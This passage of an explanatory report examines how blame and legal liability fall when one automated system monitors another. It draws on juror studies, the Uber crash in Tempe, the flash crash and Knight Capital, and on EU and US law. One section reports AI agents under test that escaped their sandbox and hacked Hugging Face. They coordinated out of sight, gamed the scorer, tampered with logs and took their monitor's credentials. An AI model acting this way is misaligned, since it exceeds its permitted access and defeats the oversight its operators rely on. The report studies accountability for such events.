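| 10 | 55 | 35 | The deployer took all of it. |
| 12 | 47 | 41 | Everyone's share grew in proportion. |
| 25 | 30 | 45 | The victim and the user took all of it and some of the deployer's share too. |

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when fault moves from the AI system to the victim or the user. Blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73 per cent) if the deployer ought to take the AI system's whole share, and in 26 of 95 (27 per cent) if it is acceptable for everyone's share to grow in proportion.

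The higher figure depends on the moral assumption that a company should answer for everything its AI system does, as an employer answers for its staff. Nguyen and colleagues give arguments for this assumption but do not commit to it. Both figures may also include some ordinary inconsistency in the mock jurors' answers, because the study had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing that AI systems cannot be at fault. Even the lower figure is worrying, because a victim who is assigned more of the fault may receive less compensation. Explaining to the mock jurors how their percentages would affect the damages rarely changed their findings much.

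In the hypothetical hospital, the patient did nothing wrong, so blame would more probably shift to the nurse or the hospital. The experiment cannot show how jurors would divide the monitor's share of the blame between the two companies that supplied the equipment. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately left out the division between a model's developer and its deployer, because companies can settle that in a contract.

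About two thirds of the mock jurors never blamed the AI system. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) offers a likely explanation. In its three studies, with 1,153 people, how much participants blamed a machine depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who thought so blamed it as much as they blamed the people involved, and the others did not blame it. An average blame score for a machine can therefore be misleading. In the experiment with cars, an average of 57 out of 100 might mean that most people considered the machine moderately blameworthy, or that some blamed it fully and others not at all.

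### Where the results agree and clash

When only one party makes the mistake or chooses the harmful act, people mostly blame that party, whether it is a human or a machine. When both are at fault, or nobody knows which one was, they tend to blame the human more. This explains why two of the studies seem to disagree. In Carro and Lagnado's study, only the AI system had decided to break the law, and participants blamed it more than the user who had asked it to make money. In Nyilasy and colleagues' study, nobody knew who had made the mistake, and participants blamed the human more.

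Other disagreements remain. Carro and Lagnado cite two more studies of self-driving cars, by Mei and colleagues and by Franklin and colleagues, in which participants blamed the humans less than the machines.

The size of the effect also varies a great deal within Awad and Levine's work. In their last two studies, the vignettes looked like newspaper articles. Among 375 people from the same online marketplace as before, the human scored 10.7 points higher than the machine. In a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was only 2.6 points. This small difference is probably real, since it went in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups.

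Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with car manufacturers when both the driver and the car make mistakes, and suggest that federal law may have to set the safety standards instead. A difference of 2.6 points out of 100 is a weak reason for such standards, though there may be stronger reasons. The last two studies did not include a car with two machine drivers, so the comparison that matters most for layered control rests on one survey from September 2017, when few people had any experience of AI systems that act by themselves.

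The results also depend on how participants' judgments are measured. Nyilasy and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both had participants divide a fixed total, so giving the human a larger share meant giving the machine a smaller one. Their results cannot show whether participants thought worse of the human or better of the machine. When participants rate each party separately, as in the experiment with cars, one party's score can fall without another's rising.

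### What vignettes can show

Vignettes can isolate a cause because two of them can differ only in whether the monitor was a human, which is never true of two real crashes. A vignette can also state exactly who made which mistake, which removes the uncertainty investigators face. Settling the facts in advance is also a weakness, because real jurors have to decide what happened as well as whom to blame. Real jurors also hear lawyers and witnesses and discuss the case with one another, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors worked alone online for less than an hour.

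Participants also know that nobody was hurt. Awad and Levine reply that the research showing large differences between hypothetical and real situations is mostly about how people would act themselves, and that judgments about strangers may be more reliable. That is plausible for the car experiment, but less reassuring for the studies in which people imagined themselves making a mistake at a bank, because accepting responsibility for an imaginary loan has no consequences.

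Even perfect evidence about whom people blame would not show whom they should blame. The participants who felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented were mistaken, however many felt that way. A jury would also be mistaken to blame the hypothetical nurse merely because she was the only human on the ward.

Awad and Levine found that participants gave similar blame scores to cars and to the companies that made them. This counts against the argument that people are right to blame a machine less because it cannot deserve blame, since they should then blame the company behind it more. Lima and colleagues report that some philosophers regard blame as a social practice that does not depend on what the wrongdoer is like, so people can extend it to machines if this is useful. That view still requires evidence that blaming the machine is useful, which a survey of who blames it cannot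 provide.

The experiments are most useful for predicting whom people will blame. A hospital can learn from them that the public may blame its nurse for a failure of the monitor, and a judge can learn that jurors may need a reminder to consider the parties who were not on the ward.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers asked people to judge a machine from one company that monitored a machine from another. An experiment could use the invented hospital to test this. Half the participants would read about the missed overdose and half about the blocked antibiotic. The experimenters could also vary whether one company or two made the products, whether the hospital had tested them together, and whether a nurse was on the ward, which makes 16 versions. With 150 people for each, as Nyilasy and colleagues planned for their studies, the experiment would need 2,400 participants, about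 a third more than their four studies combined.

Participants should rate how much blame each company, the hospital, the regulator and the nurse deserve separately, and then divide 100 points of blame among them. The separate ratings would show whether a second company reduces the blame on the first, and the points would show whom a jury might ask to pay.

The study of the car with two machine drivers suggests that people would blame both products equally for the overdose, but the study of the two programs that hacked bank accounts suggests they would blame the dosing system slightly more, because it was the one that acted. The bank study also suggests that people would blame the hospital less if it had bought the systems from two companies. If so, hospitals would have a reason unrelated to patient safety to use two suppliers.

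## Who was held to account in actual failures?

Unlike in a vignette, the parties to a real accident hire lawyers, settle out of court and write their own accounts of events. Few cases in which one machine was supposed to control another have had a public investigation. The most useful are the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018; a sudden fall in American share prices in 2010; and a breach of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. The trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012 serve only as a contrast, because the firm had no machine that could have stopped the one that failed.

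### The disabled brakes in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental driving system built by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which could have acted as a monitor for Uber's system. But Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, and Volvo had given Uber the means to do so. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module could not choose between competing commands.

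Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and ignored her earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent, but avoiding one would have required harder braking than its design permitted. It waited for a second, a delay that prevents some needless emergency stops, then sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez heard the alarm about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any driver to react.

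Volvo later simulated what its automatic braking would have done. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, compared with 39 in the actual crash. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car had also approached at 45 miles per hour, slightly above the 43-mile-per-hour design limit of Volvo's pedestrian detection. But even a much weaker result would mean that switching off the automatic braking had removed a real chance of saving her.

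The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers, and lack of measures against their complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It listed nothing that Volvo had done. The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

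Vasquez had control that night, unlike the operators Elish describes. She spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down, including most of the last six seconds. She said she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its records show that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

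But the NTSB also called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. If it was typical, Uber could have expected it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had reduced the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. A camera in the car pointed at Vasquez, yet Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

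Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

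After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking functions available while its own system was driving. So engineers could solve the incompatibility, and Uber had chosen to test on public roads before they did. On Porter's account, that choice is a better reason to blame Uber than anything its software did in the last six seconds before the crash.

### A pause that worked

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what is known as the flash crash. The staff of two market regulators published the official inquiry as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises. A fund manager was using a program to sell a very large number of E-Minis, contracts that track an index of major American shares. The program sold about 35,000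 of them in 13 minutes while buyers disappeared.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completes no trades (IFM, 2011). After the pause, prices steadied and began to rise, although the fund manager's program went on selling until 2:51.

The pause was a controlling system that could block trades from every trading program in that market at once. CME had built none of those programs and did not have to find out which was causing the trouble. The hypothetical hospital's monitor has a harder task because it must assess each dose, while the pause only had to detect that something was badly wrong with the market. Mistakenly blocking an antibiotic can also do much more harm than a mistaken pause, which would have delayed traders by five seconds.

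It is uncertain how much the pause helped. Prices were at their lowest when it began, which suggests that it had some effect. But a safeguard that acts only when prices are extreme will often act just before they would have recovered anyway.

The safeguard also covered only one market. A second shortage of buyers developed in individual shares, which had no comparable safeguard, and regulators responded by adding one. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that, under rules approved that June, exchanges would stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The regulators treated the missing safeguard as a gap in the market's design and did not look for somebody who should have built it earlier.

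The official inquiry found that a firm had hedged its investments rather abruptly, and it found no market manipulation. Drum (2010), writing in Mother Jones, thought the absence of manipulation made matters worse, because regulators can at least try to police it. Years later, American prosecutors did charge a trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market that day, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. His case concerned his own orders and did not change who was responsible for automatic safeguards.

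### Knight Capital without a machine supervisor

Knight Capital used an automated router to split its customers' share orders and send them to the market. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new software in July 2012 missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still contained an old function that could no longer detect when an order was complete. On 1 August, the new software's settings activated that function. Within 45 minutes, the router had turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

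There was no automatic control between the router and the market that could have stopped this. Another part of Knight's software registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it could not send this information to the router. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool showed the unwanted shares accumulating, but it gave no alarms, did not display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce, and could not block orders. The account that received the shares had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight had an automatic shutdown, but only for certain strategies of one trading group.

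Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After trading began, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers.

The SEC took action only against Knight. It faulted the firm for not requiring a second person to check the work of the technician who made the mistake. It did not penalise the chief executive, who had signed a certificate about the firm's controls without noticing that its wording was defective. Knight agreed to pay $12 million for breaking a rule on market access and to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

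The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost. Knight's owners bore most of the cost. Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reported that the shares lost three quarters of their value in two days, and that the rival firm Getco helped to rescue Knight and later merged with it. A firm that can destroy itself in 45 minutes has a strong reason to maintain safeguards even without the threat of a fine. Yet when Knight lost nearly 7.5 million dollars in October 2011 because one of its systems traded on test data, it corrected that system without reviewing the others.

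### What OpenAI's monitoring detected in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, inside environments meant to be isolated from the internet. Some agents got out by exploiting flaws in a shared software service. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using login details that other people had left exposed online and flaws in the company's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of source code. They were looking for material that would help them complete the test.

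Several machines should have limited what the agents did. Network controls were supposed to keep them in, a cybersecurity tool watched for suspicious activity, and an automated scorer judged their answers. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes what the monitoring and the staff noticed:

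| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand the importance of the message board. |
| 27 June | The cybersecurity tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the network. | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop. |
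| 5 July | An alarm followed the collapse of the shared software service. | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and restricted access. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 19 July | The cybersecurity tool raised an alarm about unusual account activity. | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. |

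On 27 June, the monitor correctly raised an alarm about the agents that broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. People investigated and let the agents continue. In the hypothetical hospital, the equivalent would be a nurse who answers the alarm, checks the dose and decides to give it. If the patient died, the monitor company would have a good defence, and the nurse would have to justify that decision.

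The on-call staff have a partial excuse. The test required the agents to attack computer systems, so an alarm about an attack may have looked like a sign that the test was running normally. To tell the difference, staff needed to know which systems the agents were allowed to attack, and they probably should not have had to decide that alone. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and it plans to specify who may stop a test. Both changes suggest that the earlier procedure left too much to the people on duty, so part of the responsibility lies with whoever wrote, or neglected to write, that procedure.

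By 19 July, a slow response to an alarm could endanger the monitoring itself. Less than three hours after that day's alarm, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool's sensors. A company testing hacking agents can't assume, as a hospital can with a dosing system, that they won't try to get their monitor's passwords.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

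### A controlling system that rewarded the wrong behaviour

The scorer failed in a different way from the monitor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel and within four hours found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats, including by tampering with logs.

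OpenAI's account of the models' training helps to explain this. When the intended tools were missing or broken, some models got around the restrictions and completed the task, and the automated training process rewarded them. In one training run, this behaviour became more frequent. An automated grader controls another system in the sense that its verdict shapes what that system does next. Here the grading reinforced behaviour that a separate monitor would later have to detect, and OpenAI was responsible for both the grader and the monitor.

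The test made matters worse because some of its tasks may have been impossible, as its creators had said. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been answered correctly by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. A designer can check for impossible tasks before giving them to a persistent agent, which makes the break-in less of an accident, though such tasks do not excuse it.

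OpenAI also argues that safeguards it already had would have helped. It says that a version of its monitoring that reads the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and that a second model, which reviews risky actions in its products, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These claims rest on OpenAI's own tests, some of them preliminary, which it ran after learning what to look for. The events of 27 June also showed that an alert does not by itself stop a system.

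If the claims are true, they count against OpenAI as much as in its favour. Like Uber, OpenAI had access to a second system that might have prevented the harm, but ran the dangerous one without it. OpenAI had a better reason than Uber for removing some safeguards, because filters that block hacking would defeat the purpose of a hacking test. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts someone.

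### How the companies described their own part

OpenAI accepts accountability for the breach more than it admits fault. It calls the breach an unintended result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but admits that some early warnings could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both remarks are about intent, and a company can be careless without intending harm.

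The agents also used computers hosted by the company Modal. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Modal's chief technology officer said that a customer had left an access point open to anyone and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform. OpenAI agrees with this account. The shared software service, made by JFrog, had previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI reported so that JFrog could fix them.

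These accounts can all be true. The customer's open access point, JFrog's flaws and the exposed login details each helped the agents, but the parties behind them had not agreed to guard against OpenAI's tests. OpenAI ran the agents, chose their tasks, received the alarms and had the power to stop them. The number of companies involved complicates the causes, but it is still not very hard to say that OpenAI should answer first.

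Legal consequences had barely begun by late August. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and implies no finding of fault. OpenAI had also stopped work on the research model and delayed the release of a newer model, Astra.

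The independent evidence about responsibility is incomplete. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to the opening of their report as reprinted by beSpacific (2026). They studied how the agents behaved. The decisions to let the test continue on 27 June and to resume testing on 7 July came at or before the start of that period, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for what its staff knew and why they made those decisions. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of serious incidents, but METR's central questions concern the "motives" behind the models' behaviour. An investigation modelled on the NTSB's would also examine staffing, training and who had the authority to stop the test.

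Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the breach, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies.

### Where the blame fell

| Case | Machine that could have intervened | What happened to it | Who bore the consequences |
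|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Volvo's emergency braking | Uber had disabled it. | The safety driver, by a criminal conviction; Uber, by a settlement |
| Flash crash, 2010 | The exchange's automatic pause | It worked in the market it covered. | Nobody, as far as the pause was concerned |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | None | – | The firm, by a fine; its shareholders, by most of the loss |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring tool | It raised alarms, and staff let the test continue. | OpenAI, by investigations and delays as of late August |

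Tempe is the only case in which the nearest human was punished. Knight's technician and OpenAI's on-call staff also made decisions that allowed the harm to happen, but the official accounts do not name them. Based on the experiments on public blame, one would expect them to have faced more trouble. One difference is that somebody died in Tempe. Another is that watching the car was Vasquez's entire job, whereas Knight's technician was one of several people who could have caught the missing software. Vasquez's case is weak evidence of a bias against humans, because she had neglected her duty. The stronger complaint is that nobody at Uber faced a comparable judgement for leaving her alone with that duty and without Volvo's automatic braking.

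No maker of a controlling system paid anything, which is hard to object to because Volvo's automatic braking was switched off, CME's pause worked as intended, and OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm. These cases therefore offer no precedent for the central problem in the hypothetical hospital, where the monitor was switched on but raised no alarm.

In all three failures, the operator had left a gap it could have closed. Uber disabled a second system, Knight never linked its limits to its router, and OpenAI kept testing after the alarms. The legal results so far differ considerably, however. Knight had broken a rule that already required automated controls, so the SEC did not have to prove who had caused what share of the loss. Arizona had imposed few requirements on testing, and the criminal case there focused on one driver's conduct.

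## How does the law divide liability?

Legislators have written hardly any law for machines that control other machines, so the family in the hypothetical case would mostly rely on general rules about defective products and careless conduct. In the European Union, the family would have the best chance against the two companies, because it would not need to prove that either was careless. In the United States, it would probably sue both companies and the hospital, and the amount it received could depend on the state and on which of the three still had money.

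### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on "providers", who develop AI systems and supply them to others, and on "deployers", such as the hypothetical hospital, who use them. Regulators enforce these duties. The Act gives an injured patient no right to compensation, but a breach can help the patient win a claim under other laws.

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU law requires an independent body to assess. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, redefines a safety component as a component of a product or an AI system whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose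 failure would endanger them.

The hypothetical monitor has a safety purpose, since its only function is to stop dangerous doses. Its provider determines its official purpose and might be tempted to describe it as a convenience for busy pharmacists. Systems used only for convenience do not normally qualify as safety components, but they do if their failure would endanger people.

The monitor is less clearly a component, because the hospital bought it separately from another company. This is the earlier question of whether the arrangement is one system or two. The answer may not matter legally for the hospital, since software for treating patients is often a medical device in its own right. It would matter in a field where the law requires an assessment of the controlled system but not of a separate product that checks it.

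If the dosing system is high-risk, the monitor cannot replace human oversight. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires designers to build high-risk systems so that "natural persons" (human beings) can oversee them effectively. It also lets the provider build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. The monitor could be one of those measures, but a person must still oversee the system. According to the European Commission's page on *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse with forty patients and no screen showing the doses, for example, does not have the necessary support.

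The Act does not specify how much this person may delegate to the monitor. She does not have to check every dose, but if she reacts only to alarms, she cannot oversee the monitor itself. If the monitor is also high-risk, the hospital would probably need someone to check a sample of the doses that triggered no alarm.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. If the dosing company had built the monitor into its product, the two companies would have needed such an agreement. But the hypothetical hospital bought the products separately, so neither company supplies the other, and Article 25 does not require them to exchange anything.

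The hospital could get more information if it became a provider itself, for example by substantially modifying one of the systems. The original provider would then have to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, which the hospital needed before it combined the products. However, the hospital would also take on a provider's legal duties. Connecting two products according to their instructions probably isn't a substantial modification.

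None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for products and safety components, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The later date would presumably apply to the invented hospital's equipment. Even after that date, a company that had already sold one unit of a model could keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements.

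### Defective products in the EU

The family would claim compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers strictly liable and expressly covers software.

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (The EU corrected this date from 9 December in the original text.) Rules from 1985 still apply to older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software. If the hypothetical dosing system reached the market in October 2026 and the monitor in January 2027, a court would have to judge them under different laws.

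A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The monitor company's main defence, that missing one error in 20 is consistent with what it promised, is weaker under this test. The patient never agreed to that promise, and if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to do so. The company can still point to its instructions and labelling, which also count. The family cannot win merely by showing that a better monitor was available.

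The directive has no similar provision for a monitor that intervenes too much, although a court could still find the monitor defective for blocking the antibiotic. This difference gives the monitor company a reason to make its product intervene more often. But the public puts almost all the blame on the monitor after a bad intervention, which gives the company a reason to make it intervene less often.

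Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product in question. This matters in the invented case of the child whose record gave no weight. Both products met their specifications, but the directive does not make that a complete defence. The monitor company knew that its product would receive data from a dosing system, and could have considered what would happen if that system guessed the weight.

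Both companies would probably have to pay for the tenfold overdose. If so, they are jointly and severally liable, so the family can collect the whole amount from either. The company that pays can then claim a contribution from the other under national law. Neither can reduce its liability to the patient by proving that the hospital set the threshold badly, or exclude that liability by contract.

If the dosing company had built the monitor into its own product, it would also be liable for the monitor's defects. The hypothetical hospital is not normally liable under the directive, because it only uses the products. It could count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified one of them and put it into service, but changing a threshold that the supplier made adjustable is unlikely to qualify as a substantial modification.

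### Evidence and presumptions

The European Union's directive lets the family demand relevant evidence from the companies it is suing once it has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible. Courts must keep these demands proportionate and can protect trade secrets. They can also order a company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

The directive does not require a company to keep its logs. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, but only once the Act's other duties for high-risk systems take effect. Until then, a dosing company that deletes its records after 30 days may have nothing to disclose. If a company fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose, the court presumes that its product was defective.

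A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. A tenfold overdose looks like an obvious malfunction of the dosing system. The monitor's failure to flag the overdose is harder to classify, because everyone knew the monitor would sometimes miss errors.

If the family establishes a defect and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. If the case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the family may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The companies can try to rebut these presumptions.

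A company also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The published studies of shared errors would make this defence difficult for two products built on language models. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany will generally keep it. A shared weakness that nobody could have discovered might therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

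EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. By about August 2026, according to Reed Smith, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. A family in a country that misses the deadline could not enforce the directive directly against a company, because directives bind governments. But national courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could.

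### The hospital and the withdrawn directive

A claim against the hypothetical hospital would depend mainly on national law about negligence and contracts. The family would have to show, for example, that a careful hospital would have tested the two systems together, and that doing so would have prevented the overdose. The presumptions about defective products would not help the family prove this.

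In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did or failed to do. This presumption would have been well suited to cases where a monitoring system failed to raise an alert. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

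The withdrawal matters more for layered control than for most uses of AI, because all three failures described earlier involved a gap that the operator could have closed. The Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue the companies that supply the machines, but patients still have to rely on national law to sue an operator that combined them badly.

### Dividing 100,000 dollars in the United States

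American law on injuries varies from state to state. The family could sue the hypothetical hospital for negligence, perhaps because it chose a careless threshold or never tested the two systems together. It could sue the companies for negligence or for selling a defective product. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and if a court decides it isn't, the family has to prove the companies were careless.

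Federal approval may also protect a company. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims about medical devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Much medical software gets a less demanding review, which usually leaves such claims open. The kind of review the monitor received could therefore determine whether the family can sue its maker.

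Suppose the patient's loss is 100,000 dollars, and a jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the dosing company, 30 per cent to the monitor company and 20 per cent to the hospital. The monitor company is bankrupt and has no insurance. The patient's compensation depends on which of the rules described by Nguyen and colleagues the state has adopted.

| Rule | What it means | What the patient receives |
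|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Each party pays only its own share. | $70,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Any party at fault may have to pay the whole amount. | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability with a 51 per cent threshold | Only a party with at least 51 per cent of the fault may have to pay the whole amount. | $70,000 |

Under full joint and several liability, the dosing company and the hospital have to cover the missing 30,000 dollars. If they divide it in proportion to their fault, the dosing company pays about 71,400 dollars in total and the hospital about 28,600.

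In a state with the 51 per cent threshold, adding a monitor can cost the patient money. If the hospital had used the dosing system alone, the jury might have assigned 80 per cent of the fault to the dosing company and 20 per cent to the hospital. The dosing company would have been liable for the whole loss. With the monitor company included, the dosing company's share falls to 50 per cent, which is below the threshold, and the patient cannot collect the 30,000 dollars that the bankrupt company owes.

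Joint and several liability can be harsh on a party that was only slightly at fault. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the victim and one defendant are each 1 per cent at fault, and another defendant is 98 per cent at fault. The victim can collect 99,000 dollars from the defendant who is 1 per cent at fault. Joint and several liability is easier to justify in the invented case, because each system's failure was necessary for the whole injury.

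If the patient was partly at fault, for example because he gave the wrong weight on a form, most states reduce his compensation. If he bore 1 per cent of the fault, he would lose 1,000 dollars in those states, but he would receive nothing in the few that still apply contributory negligence. Some states use a compromise that bars victims from compensation only if their share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 per cent.

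### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado has adopted an explicit rule for dividing fault between the companies that build automated decision systems and those that use them, but it covers only discrimination claims. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about such matters as jobs, loans and health care. If a system materially influences a decision that unlawfully discriminates against somebody, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to each developer and deployer.

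A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also voids contracts in which one side promises to pay for discrimination caused by the other's conduct, with an exception for developers whose systems were used in unintended ways. A large company therefore generally cannot use its bargaining power to make a small customer bear its share of the liability, though both sides can still buy insurance.

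This rule covers only discrimination, so it would not apply to the hypothetical overdose. But if the dosing system had learned to give Black patients too little pain relief and the monitor had let those doses pass, the dosing company and the hospital could both be liable. The monitor company could argue that its monitor did not influence the decision because it raised no alarm. The family would reply that the hospital gave the dose because the monitor had cleared it.

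Most of the law's duties do not apply to hospitals covered by federal health privacy rules or to medical devices overseen by the FDA. This exemption does not mention the rule on dividing fault, but it does cover the section that defines "developer" and "deployer", so it is unclear how a court would apply the rule to a hospital. The law also sets no method for calculating relative fault, so a court would have to choose among methods that can produce very different shares from the same facts.

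Firewalls and spam filters, two common kinds of controlling system, are outside the law's definition of decision-making technology.

### Laws that name who must answer

Two laws prevent much of this argument by specifying in advance who is responsible for an automated system. One is the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automated controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset limits or appear to be mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

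A broker can buy its trading program and controls from other companies, but it remains responsible for both. The SEC enforced this rule against Knight Capital. Under a similar rule, the hypothetical hospital would be responsible for its monitor, no matter who built it. The rule is designed to protect markets and does not itself compensate people who lose money.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how it drives. If one program inside the car fails to stop another from making a dangerous turn, the regulator can hold this entity to account without first determining which program was at fault. Companies that run vehicles with no one on board in charge need a separate licence.

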